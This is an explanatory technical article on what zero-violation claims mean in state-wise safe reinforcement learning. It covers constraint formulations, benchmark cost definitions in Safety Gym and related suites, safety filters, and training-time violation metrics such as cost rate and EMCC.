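# Measuring zero-violation claims in state-wise safe reinforcement learning

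## State-wise constraints and what a zero-violation claim asserts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that grades the result. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. A robot rewarded for speed learns to go fast, but nothing in this procedure keeps it from hitting people or walls. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number at each step, the cost, which marks unsafe behaviour and is often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one.

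State-wise safe reinforcement learning requires the safety constraint to hold at every step. Many papers in this area report zero violations, but researchers use that phrase for several different results, some much stronger than others. The first difference is in how they formulate the constraint.

### Two ways to write the constraint

The more common formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the loop of states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost function $C$ and a budget $d$, and it admits a policy $\pi$ only if

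$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\le d.$$

Here $\tau$ is one episode's sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, $H$ is its last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. The sum in the brackets is the episodic cost. Many papers also discount later costs, which does not matter here. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and attribute this one's popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward, which lets researchers reuse existing methods.

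The state-wise version drops both the sum and the average. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require that

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w \quad \text{for every transition in every episode,}$$

where $w$ is the most that a single transition may cost. With a cost of 1 or 0, $w$ is 0. One of their examples is a robot holding a glass, which may let go only over a stable surface. Careful handling for the rest of the day does not mend a glass that the robot has already dropped.

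*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites 25 as a typical budget for Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. An episode of 1,000 steps, 20 of them unsafe, has an episodic cost of 20 and so meets that budget. But it breaks the state-wise constraint 20 times, and one unsafe step would have been enough to fail.

Strictly, the budget applies to the average over episodes, which makes it looser still. Nine episodes with no unsafe step and a tenth with 250 also average 25. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much damage can vary between episodes. At each step, the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If the expected damage may be at most $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$. For $c=5$ that probability is 5/6, so one episode in six ends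 with no damage and about 13% end with more than double the limit. If the limit must instead hold with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times in every episode.

In theory, setting $d=0$ closes the gap. Costs are never negative, so if their average is zero, no episode with nonzero probability contains an unsafe step. Wagner and colleagues use this fact to apply ordinary CMDP algorithms to hard constraints, but the methods they compared still produced unsafe episodes when trained toward a limit of zero.

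A "state-wise" constraint can limit either the expected cost or the actual cost at each step, and Wachi and colleagues list these as separate constraints. Suppose a robot has a 2% chance of being unsafe at step 300. Its expected cost there is 0.02, which satisfies a limit of 0.02 on expected cost, yet one episode in fifty contains a violation at that step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines its state-wise constraint in terms of expected cost.

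### Adding up violations without offsets

Where violations do occur, researchers need a total. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up only the amounts by which the cost exceeds the threshold $w$, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\{c(s_h^k)-w,\;0\}.$$

Suppose the threshold $w$ is 0.5 and two steps cost 0.9 and 0.1. Their differences from the threshold are +0.4 and −0.4, so a plain sum gives zero, while the step-wise sum counts only the excess and gives 0.4. The usual CMDP measure subtracts an allowance from the whole episode's expected cost, so low-cost steps can offset high-cost ones. This makes no sense for collisions, because a wide berth at step 41 does not undo an impact at step 40. Since the step-wise sum allows no offsets, it is zero only if every step kept within the threshold,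 whereas a plain sum can be zero with any number of unsafe steps.

The sum uses each state's average cost, so a noisy cost reading can exceed the threshold without adding to the sum. The theorems built on this sum also mostly limit how fast it grows. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) applies the sum to costs that depend on the action as well as the state, and permits violations while the agent explores. Its bound, like that of Xiong and colleagues, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, on top of a fixed amount. Running a hundred times more episodes raises the growing part about tenfold, so violations per episode become rarer while the total may keep rising. Xiong and colleagues explain that they do not aim for zero violations because their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and no action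 it can trust to be safe, so it has to discover some unsafe states by entering them.

### During training or after it

An agent that learns by entering unsafe states may still finish with a policy that avoids them. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues divide the field into safety after convergence, which requires only the final policy to satisfy the constraint, and safety during training, which requires every intermediate policy to satisfy it too.

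In the paper on policy optimization, Zhao and colleagues describe a fundamental limitation of the stricter requirement: nobody can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without some prior knowledge of the system's dynamics, that is, how actions change the state. Some methods start from a set of policies already known to be safe and push the agent back whenever it strays outside that set. Others start from one safe policy and widen the permitted region only as the data confirm that the next piece is safe. Both explore less freely than a method that tolerates accidents.

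Which phase matters depends on where training happens. Wagner and colleagues disregard training violations because they assume a simulator or a controlled setting that contains the damage. For a robot that learns on a factory floor, the training count matters because violations during training can break equipment.

### A filter around the policy, or a policy that is safe by itself

One design lets the policy propose any action and places a safety filter between the policy and the machine. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter as an automatic process that monitors proposed actions and changes them, when necessary, to keep the system out of situations it may be unable to escape. The common minimal version passes an admissible action unchanged and replaces any other with the closest admissible one. Filters differ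 in which actions they admit. A control barrier function filter uses a function $h$ of the state that is nonnegative on the safe set, and requires $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the system is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not go further. Other filters simulate future states and accept an action only if the system could still reach a condition known to be safe, such as a standstill.

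The other design trains safety into the policy and adds no safeguard afterwards. The simplest way is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. Lagrangian methods adjust that multiple during training, and trust-region methods limit each update so that the estimated cost stays within bounds. State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), by Zhao and colleagues, limits the expected value of the highest cost of any step in an episode. With costs of 1 and 0, this is the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step, which is much closer to a state-wise constraint than a budget of 25. However, the same policy must now balance reward and safety. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small penalty can permit violations and a large one can make the policy overcautious.

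The distinction between the designs is not always clear. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, make the correction the final layer of the policy and train the network through it. When the filter is separate, it alone may be responsible for a zero-violation count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements: engineers can add the filter only at deployment, run it during training as well, or also train the policy on the filter's corrections so that it proposes safe actions unaided. If the filter merely runs during training, the policy may come to rely on it. The filter also kept the policy's own mistakes from reaching the environment, so the earlier count gives no evidence about how the policy will behave if someone removes the filter.

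### A theorem or a tally

A zero-violation claim can be a proved guarantee or an observed count. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent whose every action passes through a perfect filter never leaves the safe set, whatever learning algorithm proposes the actions. They define a perfect filter as one that blocks exactly the actions that could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every episode starts inside the set, and that the dynamics do not change over time.

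A guarantee of zero violations has to exclude starting states from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour two metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash. Xiong and colleagues call such states potentially unsafe.

Other proofs depend on other conditions. Yun and colleagues assume that the system's equations of motion are known and contain no randomness. Zhao and colleagues found that every theoretical guarantee in the methods they surveyed depended on an assumption about the dynamics or on some prior knowledge, and that weaker assumptions gave weaker guarantees, such as ones that hold only with high probability. When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer applies. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, a neural network that only approximated the perfect filter allowed some violations.

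A paper can report zero observed violations without a proof, but the result covers only the episodes that were run. Zhang and colleagues recorded no violations from feasible starts in two simulated tasks, and they state that their controller has no formal guarantee because its learned estimate of safety contains errors. A test can also miss failures by chance, since a policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in each episode has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent episodes without a failure.

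A zero-violation theorem can also bound expected cost rather than rule out unsafe steps. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees "zero constraint violation" for every policy that its algorithm executes while learning. A policy counts as safe when its expected cost stays within the threshold, so an individual episode may contain unsafe steps without violating the guarantee. The stepwise variant also limits an expected cost, at one designated step. The result holds with high probability, and in its basic form it requires knowing a strictly safe policy and its costs in advance.

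### The five parts of a claim

A zero-violation claim has a definite meaning only if it fixes five things:

1. What counts as a violation. Zhang and colleagues set out to protect bystanders, so when their humanoid robot falls over without entering the protected area, the episode counts as safe.
2. In which phase the zero holds: throughout training, or only for the finished policy.
3. Whether the filter was on. A result for the policy and filter together does not carry over to the policy alone.
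4. Over how many steps. For an observed count this is the size of the sample, including the number of episodes and of separately trained policies. For a theorem it is the horizon, which may be infinite.
5. In which system. This may be a set of equations, a particular simulator or a physical machine. Zhang and colleagues also ran their controller on a real humanoid, but report no safety statistics for it.

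The result Oh and colleagues report for their stronger filter has all five parts. With the filter on, a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium crossed no wall and hit no pillar during training, over 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on another, in each of five separate runs.

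## How a benchmark decides that a step is unsafe

In most papers, a benchmark defines what counts as a violation. A benchmark is a shared set of simulated tasks whose code returns a cost along with the reward at every step. A report of zero violations therefore means that this code never returned a positive cost.

### From simulator state to cost

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, set the pattern for many later benchmarks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its tasks. A robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box across a floor that also holds things to avoid. Hazards are danger zones shown as circles on the floor. Vases are small fragile blocks, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move by themselves.

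At each step the agent chooses an action, and the physics simulator MuJoCo computes where everything is a fraction of a second later. The benchmark then checks the new state for unsafe interactions, such as a robot inside a hazard or touching a pillar. It records a separate cost for each kind of object the robot must avoid in that task, and combines these into a single cost.

In the version of the hazard test used by OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the cost is 1 if the robot is within 0.2 metres of a hazard's centre and 0 otherwise. The hazard is a circle with a radius of 0.2 metres, but the code measures from a single point on the robot, so part of the body can overlap the circle while the cost is still 0.

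By default, each cost in Safety Gym is an indicator equal to 0 or 1. The aggregate can be either the sum of these costs or a flag that is 1 if any of them is positive. If the robot touches a gremlin while standing in a hazard, the sum is 2 and the flag is 1. Ray and colleagues use the flag in their experiments, so their episodic cost is the number of unsafe steps. Both aggregates are zero in exactly the same episodes, but nonzero totals are comparable only if they use the same aggregate.

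*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. The harder version of its goal task has ten hazards and ten vases, with separate cost channels for hazards, vase contact and vase velocity. The costs can sum to 3 in a single step, when a robot inside a hazard knocks a vase.

The easier version also contains a vase, but hitting it adds no cost, so a robot could run into it in every episode and still finish with zero cost. Safety Gym's easier pushing task likewise contains a pillar that the robot can also hit without adding cost. Zero cost on these tasks therefore does not mean zero collisions, and a reader has to check which objects carry a cost at each level.

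### Speed limits for walking robots

Safety-Gymnasium also has locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the cost is

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_t>v_{\max}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v_t$ is the current speed and $v_{\max}$ the limit. For most bodies the speed combines motion forwards and sideways. The Swimmer moves by swinging from side to side, so its test uses only the forward part.

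The developers trained each body for a million steps with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost, and set the speed limit at half the highest speed it reached. They did not base the limits on any estimate of harm. In the current version, the limit is about 2.62 metres per second for the four-legged Ant and 0.74 for the one-legged Hopper.

The limits have also changed between versions. The Humanoid's limit fell from 2.35 in the first version to 1.41 in the current one, while the Hopper's roughly doubled. A Humanoid that runs at a steady 2 metres per second never violates the old limit but violates the new one at every step. Any claim of zero violations on these tasks therefore needs to state which version was used.

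### What an indicator discards

An indicator is easy to interpret. It shows whether a violation occurred, which is the essential fact for a strict state-wise constraint, but not how severe the violation was. A robot gets a cost of 1 whether it is one centimetre inside a hazard or at its centre, and whether it brushes a pillar lightly or crashes into it hard. An Ant gets a cost of 1 whether it is slightly above its speed limit or at twice the limit. The indicator also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a step far from any hazard, since both get a cost of 0.

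Indicators can also assign the same cost to different kinds of harm. MetaUrban simulates city streets and pavements, and its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page gives a default cost of 1.0 for hitting a vehicle, a person or an object such as a traffic cone. An episodic cost of 3 could therefore mean that the agent hit three cones or three people. Users can change these values, so a published total is hard to interpret unless the paper gives them.

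Duration is ambiguous too. Fifty unsafe steps may be one contact that lasts fifty steps or fifty contacts that last one step each. A robot leaning against a pillar and a robot repeatedly ramming it can have the same episodic cost. To separate the two, a researcher can count events, meaning the steps at which the cost changes from 0 to 1:

$$N_{\text{events}}=\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\{c_t=1 \text{ and } c_{t-1}=0\}.$$

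The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and the cost before the first step counts as 0. The long contact gives one event and the fifty short ones give fifty. Event counts also have weaknesses. If the robot enters a second hazard before leaving the first, the aggregate flag stays at 1 and the two entries count as one event. If a robot rattling against a pillar loses contact for a single step, one collision counts as two.

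The number of collisions counted also depends on whether an episode continues after the first one. If the software ends the episode at the first collision, no episode can contain more than one. MetaUrban lets the episode continue, so an agent can incur further costs after the first collision.

A graded cost, such as the distance from the robot to the edge of the hazard it has entered, keeps some of the information that a binary cost loses. OmniSafe's hazard test has a switch that turns off the binary form, and Safety Gym's cost functions are also configurable. But the sum of graded costs over an episode is ambiguous, because ten steps at a depth of one centimetre have the same total as one step at ten centimetres. A paper that reports severity therefore needs to give the maximum cost at a single step as well as the sum.

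### Hazards to drive through and obstacles to hit

What counts as an unsafe step also depends on whether the hazard is solid. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on Safety Gym, classifies constraints by three properties. The first is whether the constraint is trespassable, meaning that violating it does not alter the robot's motion. The second is whether its object is immovable, movable when pushed, or moving by itself. The third is whether it applies on a flat floor or in three-dimensional space, where a drone has to avoid floating spheres.

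A robot can pass through a hazard in Safety Gym, and the only consequence is a cost of 1 for each step spent inside. The depth of the intrusion is well defined, but there is no force to measure because nothing touches the robot. A robot cannot enter a pillar, so the severity of that violation lies in the force or speed of the impact. The physics also affects the number of unsafe steps. A robot that bounces off a pillar at high speed may record only one, while a robot stuck gently against it may record hundreds.

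GUARD adds ghosts, which move slowly toward the robot and can be solid or let the robot pass through them. With fixed hazards, a robot can reach zero cost by standing still in a safe place. With ghosts, it may have to keep moving away. Zhao and colleagues compared eight fixed hazards with eight ghosts under the same cost rule, using TRPO, an algorithm with no safety constraint. The cost was higher with ghosts for every type of robot they tested. Zero cost with fixed hazards is therefore weaker evidence of safety than zero cost with ghosts.

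### How the length of a step changes the count

A simulator advances in small time steps, and a cost test run once per step misses whatever happens between tests. Suppose a robot cuts across the edge of a hazard and spends 0.15 seconds inside it. If the software tests the robot's position every 0.02 seconds, it records 7 or 8 unsafe steps, depending on when the tests occur. If it tests every 0.1 seconds, it records 1 or 2.

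At 0.2 seconds per step, the robot can enter and leave an unsafe area between two tests, so the software records no violation. If the timing is random, this happens a quarter of the time, even though the robot follows the same path in every case.

Shorter steps reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a path can cross the edge of a circle for an arbitrarily short distance. A theorem that covers every step has the same gap unless its proof also covers the time between steps. A correctly simulated robot cannot pass through a solid obstacle such as a pillar unnoticed, but the benchmark can still miss a brief touch that begins and ends between two tests.

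Speed also affects the count. At 2 metres per second, the robot in the example crosses the hazard in 0.075 seconds. With steps of 0.02 seconds, that counts as 3 or 4 unsafe steps instead of 7 or 8. The faster crossing has about half the cost, though it would probably be more dangerous on a real floor.

Step lengths differ between benchmarks and even between tasks in one benchmark. For Point, the simplest robot in Safety Gym, the simulator advances ten increments of 0.002 seconds per action, so a step lasts 0.02 seconds. The locomotion tasks in Safety-Gymnasium build on standard MuJoCo bodies. EnvPool, a library that runs many of these environments, lists five frames per action for the Ant, which makes a step 0.05 seconds at 0.01 seconds per frame. The Hopper's step lasts 0.008 seconds.

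Because a step lasts longer for the Ant than for the Hopper, an episodic cost budget of 25 allows the Ant to exceed its speed limit for 1.25 seconds in an episode and the Hopper for 0.2 seconds. Step duration also affects how much evidence a zero-violation result provides, since 1,000 steps amount to 50 seconds of simulated time for the Ant and 8 seconds for the Hopper. A zero-violation claim should therefore give the duration of a step as well as the number of steps.

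### Violation-depth profiles

An episodic cost is one number per episode, and an average over episodes compresses it further. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep more of the information with a curve that they call a violation-depth profile. Depth here means accumulated cost, not distance inside a hazard. If $G_t$ is the total cost from the start of the episode up to and including step $t$, the profile of a policy $\pi$ is

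$$\Omega_\pi(b)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{G_t\ge b\}\right].$$

For each level $b$, the sum counts the steps at which the accumulated cost has reached $b$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

If an episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, then the rescaled profile $(1-\gamma)\Omega_\pi(b)$ is the probability that the accumulated cost has reached $b$ by the end. The area under this curve is the expected discounted cost, which is what a budget limits.

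Two policies can have the same area under their curves even when the curves have very different shapes. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 1 at the first step of every episode, while another incurs a cost of 10 at the first step of one episode in ten, and neither incurs any cost afterwards. Both have an expected cost of 1. The first policy's rescaled curve has a height of 1 up to $b=1$ and then drops to zero. The second policy's curve has a height of 0.1 but extends to $b=10$, which shows the rare, high-cost episodes that cannot be seen in the average.

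When an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and any other step has a cost of 0, the profile's height at $b=1$ is the probability that at least one unsafe step has occurred by the random end. A state-wise constraint requires this height to be zero, which makes the rest of the profile zero too. The profile shows how far a policy is from zero violations and whether its violations are spread thinly over many episodes or concentrated in a few.

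Discounting can make late violations hard to see. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and a policy's first unsafe step is step 800 of every episode, the height at $b=1$ is about 0.0003, which would look like zero on a graph even though every full-length episode contains a violation. The profile also can't recover information missing from the cost signal. If the signal is an indicator, the profile doesn't show force or speed, and it can't distinguish one long contact from many short ones.

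Milosevic and colleagues designed the profile to find out when their training method would also satisfy a budget. The method treats each violation as if it could end the episode. After a step with cost $c$, the imagined episode survives with probability $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strictness. The agent loses reward as its probability of survival falls. If the rescaled profile has the form $e^{-b/\tau}$, then $\tau$ is the expected cost and the survival probability is $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$. A budget of $d$ then corresponds to a survival probability of at least $1/(1+\lambda d)$. With $\lambda=0.2$ and $d=25$, this minimum is one in six.

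For other profiles, the correspondence can fail badly. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the survival probability can stay fixed while the expected cost grows without limit, because once an episode has accumulated a large cost, its chance of survival is already close to zero and further violations hardly change it. Among the Safety-Gymnasium tasks they examined, the Ant and HalfCheetah running tasks came closest to the required form, and a task in which a car presses buttons was the clearest mismatch.

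The two measures always agree at exactly zero, because survival is certain only if the cost is zero. But training with the method does not ensure that a policy reaches zero, and Milosevic and colleagues state that the method offers no hard state-wise guarantee.

### Monitors for rules about order

Some safety rules concern the order of events, so a test of a single moment cannot check them. If the rule is to close a jar before lifting it, a robot carrying a closed jar looks safe but may have lifted the jar while it was still open, several seconds earlier. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm, expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

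Their rules take two forms. One requires a condition to hold at every step, such as "no object has toppled". The other, called weak until, requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. For the jar, "not lifted" must hold until "closed" does. The robot doesn't have to close the jar, but if it never does, it must never lift it.

Before an episode begins, the software converts each rule into a finite-state machine called a monitor. At each step, it reads facts such as contacts and positions from the simulator and updates each monitor's state. Breaking a rule moves its monitor into a violated state that the monitor can never leave. The cost is 1 whenever any monitor is in its violated state. The monitors do not stop the robot, so it can break a rule and still complete its task.

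Adding up this signal over an episode would be misleading. If the robot topples a cup at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode, the monitor returns 1 from step 200 to the end, for a total of 801. If it topples the cup at step 900, the total is 101. The total depends on how early the first breach occurred, and further breaches of the same rule do not change it. Peng and colleagues instead give each run a single verdict, safe or unsafe, and the monitors identify which rule failed and when.

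A safe verdict is stronger in one way than a zero from ordinary indicators, because it covers the order of events as well as individual moments. But if the first breach occurs before the robot has touched any object relevant to the task, Peng and colleagues attribute it to the starting scene rather than to the policy. A run could therefore receive a safe verdict even though its monitor returned 1 at nearly every step. They report that this exception never applied in their experiments, because every first breach came after first contact.

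An idle robot also satisfies every rule of the weak-until form. Under "strong until", the robot would eventually have to close the jar, so doing nothing would count as a violation. Peng and colleagues chose the weak form so that every violation occurs at a definite step. They report runs in which the robot never touched a relevant object as a separate category; otherwise, a policy that never moves would have a perfect safety record.

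## Counting violations during training

The cost signal marks each of the millions of steps in a training run as safe or unsafe, and researchers have to summarise the results. To check a claim of zero violations during training, they need only the number of unsafe steps, which must be 0. Benchmark papers usually report other measures, such as a rate, the length of the longest violation or the excess over a budget. Some of these can be zero even when a run contains thousands of unsafe steps.

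### Cost rate

Before Safety Gym appeared in 2019, some researchers compared plots of expected cost and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues endorsed counting and recommended doing it throughout training, not only in separate test episodes.

Their protocol has three measures. The average episodic return, meaning the total reward per episode, and the average episodic cost both describe the policy at one point in training. The cost rate describes the run as a whole:

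$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{sum of all costs in training}}{\text{number of environment steps}}.$$

With costs of 1 and 0, this is the fraction of steps that were unsafe.

The cost rate also shows whether a run met its budget on average. If a run has $K$ episodes, $N$ steps and a total cost of $C$, its average episode length is $T_{\text{ep}}=N/K$, so

$$\rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}}=\frac{C}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{K}=\frac{C}{K}.$$

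The right-hand side is the average cost of a training episode, so $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}}\le d$ means that training episodes met the budget $d$ on average. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, this allows a cost rate of up to 0.025, or one unsafe step in forty, while zero violations require a cost rate of exactly 0.

Ray and colleagues expected some disagreement about using a rate. They argued that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, and that a rate is easier to interpret than a total and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also counted all costs, not just the part above the budget, because equal sums of costs usually carry equal risk. With a budget of 25, an episode with a total cost of 24 is about as dangerous as one with a total cost of 26, but a measure of excess gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

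Ray and colleagues also pointed out two weaknesses of cost rate. First, it falls as safe training continues, even after a bad start. If an agent takes 20,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards, its cost rate is 0.02 after one million steps and 0.002 after ten million, although the damage is the same. Second, cost rate doesn't distinguish oscillating runs from steady ones. If half the episodes cost 50 and the other half cost nothing, the rate is the same as if every episode cost 25. They considered the oscillating run clearly worse because it is unstable, but still judged cost rate a good measure on balance.

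Their baseline results show how much the final policy's violations can differ from those during training. They trained each method on all 18 constrained tasks, with three seeds per task, and divided its results by those of PPO, which ignores the cost. Two of the methods are Lagrangian, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a trust-region method.

| Method | Return | Final excess over budget | Cost rate |
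|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian's final policies nearly met the budget; their excess was only 2.6% of PPO's. Over all of training, however, its cost rate was about a quarter of PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian had a smaller final excess than PPO-Lagrangian but a higher cost rate, so which method is better depends on whether safety during training or in the final policy matters more.

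Ray and colleagues rank any agent whose final policy is within the budget above any agent whose final policy is not. They consider the cost rate only when comparing agents that both end within the budget.

Rounding can also make a small cost rate look like zero. At a cost rate of 0.004, a run of 10 million steps contains 40,000 unsafe steps, but the rate rounds to 0.00 in a table with two decimal places. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) uses two decimal places for runs of this length. Its lowest reported rate is 0.01, which could mean anything from 50,000 to 150,000 unsafe steps. GUARD's tables have four decimal places, and most of its runs last 6 million steps, so an entry of 0.0000 could still mean a total cost of almost 300. Reporting the total next to the rate removes the ambiguity.

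### One short run under several measures

To compare the alternatives to cost rate, suppose an agent trains for six episodes of ten steps each, with a budget of 2 per episode.

| Episode | Cost at each step | Episodic cost | Longest unsafe stretch | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
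| 4 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In total, 18 of the 60 steps are unsafe, so the cost rate is 0.30. Multiplying by the episode length gives an average cost of 3 per episode, which is over the budget.

Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure of how long violations last, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode $\tau$, they divide the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps, $m_\tau$, by the episode's length, $l_\tau$. They then take the largest of these values in each rollout $D$, which is the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, and average over rollouts:

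$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\right].$$

They calculate this separately for each third of training, and can restrict the average to the worst fraction of rollouts. If the agent in the example updates its policy after every episode, the six values are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. EMCC is then 0.35 in the first third, 0.20 in the second and 0.15 in the last.

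A different approach is to count only the cost above the budget. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs its simulations on graphics processors, define cumulative violation as

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's evaluated episodic cost after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. This is the average excess as a fraction of the budget. In the example, treating each episode's cost as the evaluated cost, the excesses add up to 6 over six episodes. The average is 1, and dividing by the budget of 2 gives 0.5.

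Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, count epochs, the blocks of training between policy updates. Their violation frequency is the fraction of epochs in which the average episodic cost exceeds the budget. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average is back within the budget. If each episode in the example is one epoch, three of the six epochs are in violation, for a frequency of 0.5. The first violation starts at episode 1 and the cost is back within the budget at episode 3, two epochs later. The second starts at episode 4 and takes one epoch, so the average time to safety is 1.5 epochs.

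The measures disagree most about the end of the run:

| Measure | Whole run | Episodes 5 and 6 only |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | 18 | 4 |
| Cost rate | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| EMCC | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Violation frequency | 0.5 | 0 |
| Time to safety | 1.5 epochs | no violation to time |

The agent takes four unsafe steps in the last two episodes, but neither episode exceeds the budget, so the measures based on excess are zero. The total count, the cost rate and EMCC are zero only if the agent takes no unsafe steps in the period they cover.

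### How large a hidden count can be

Suppose a policy incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every 1,000-step episode and trains for 500 million steps, the length of the runs in CRAX. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the policy takes 12.5 million unsafe steps during training, but its cumulative violation is zero.

For example, CSPO, the training method that Belouadah and colleagues introduce, had a typical episodic cost of 23.7 over the last 100 epochs on Safety-Gymnasium's task of steering the Point robot to a goal. The budget was 25, so a typical epoch counts as safe. But each epoch has 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the total cost over those 100 epochs was roughly 47,000.

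Violation frequency uses only an epoch's average cost, so, as with any budget, harmless episodes can offset a very bad one. An epoch of 20 episodes counts as safe even if one has a cost of 400 and the rest have a cost of zero.

Violation counts and frequencies also depend on which part of training is measured. Belouadah and colleagues calculate violation frequency only after the first 30% of training (3 million of 10 million steps), to describe how a method behaves once it has begun to settle. In the six-episode example, leaving out the first two episodes would halve the violation frequency, from three in six to one in four, and remove half of the unsafe steps.

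With a budget of zero, violation frequency becomes the fraction of epochs that contain any unsafe step, which is a much stricter measure. Cumulative violation is undefined at a budget of zero because its formula divides by the budget. Without that division, it would be the average episodic cost.

### What the length of violations adds

Eckel and colleagues argue that one long violation does more harm than a few short ones, and that the agent learns more about where the boundary is from brief crossings. They illustrate this with two paths that have similar total costs but whose longest unsafe stretches are 8 and 3 steps. The argument applies better to hazards a robot can drive through than to solid obstacles, because a violent collision may last only one step.

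The measure was tested on Circle2D, a set of small tasks in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circular forbidden region. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the budget is 5. On the hardest level, CPO had a cost rate of 0.11, as did WCSAC, which trains against the average of the worst half of outcomes. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, equivalent to unbroken violations of 10 and 25 steps in a 50-step episode.

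CPO explored more safely by this measure, but its final policy was less safe. Its average episodic cost was 8.28, which is over the budget, while WCSAC's was 0.01.

A policy that ignores the constraint can also have a low EMCC. On the three harder levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of all five methods in the last third of training because it had learned a short route straight through the forbidden region. Its final policies had a cost of about 9 per episode, and nine unsafe steps out of 50 give an EMCC of 0.18. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC with the cost curve. A low, steady EMCC alongside a cost that stays above the budget indicates that the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

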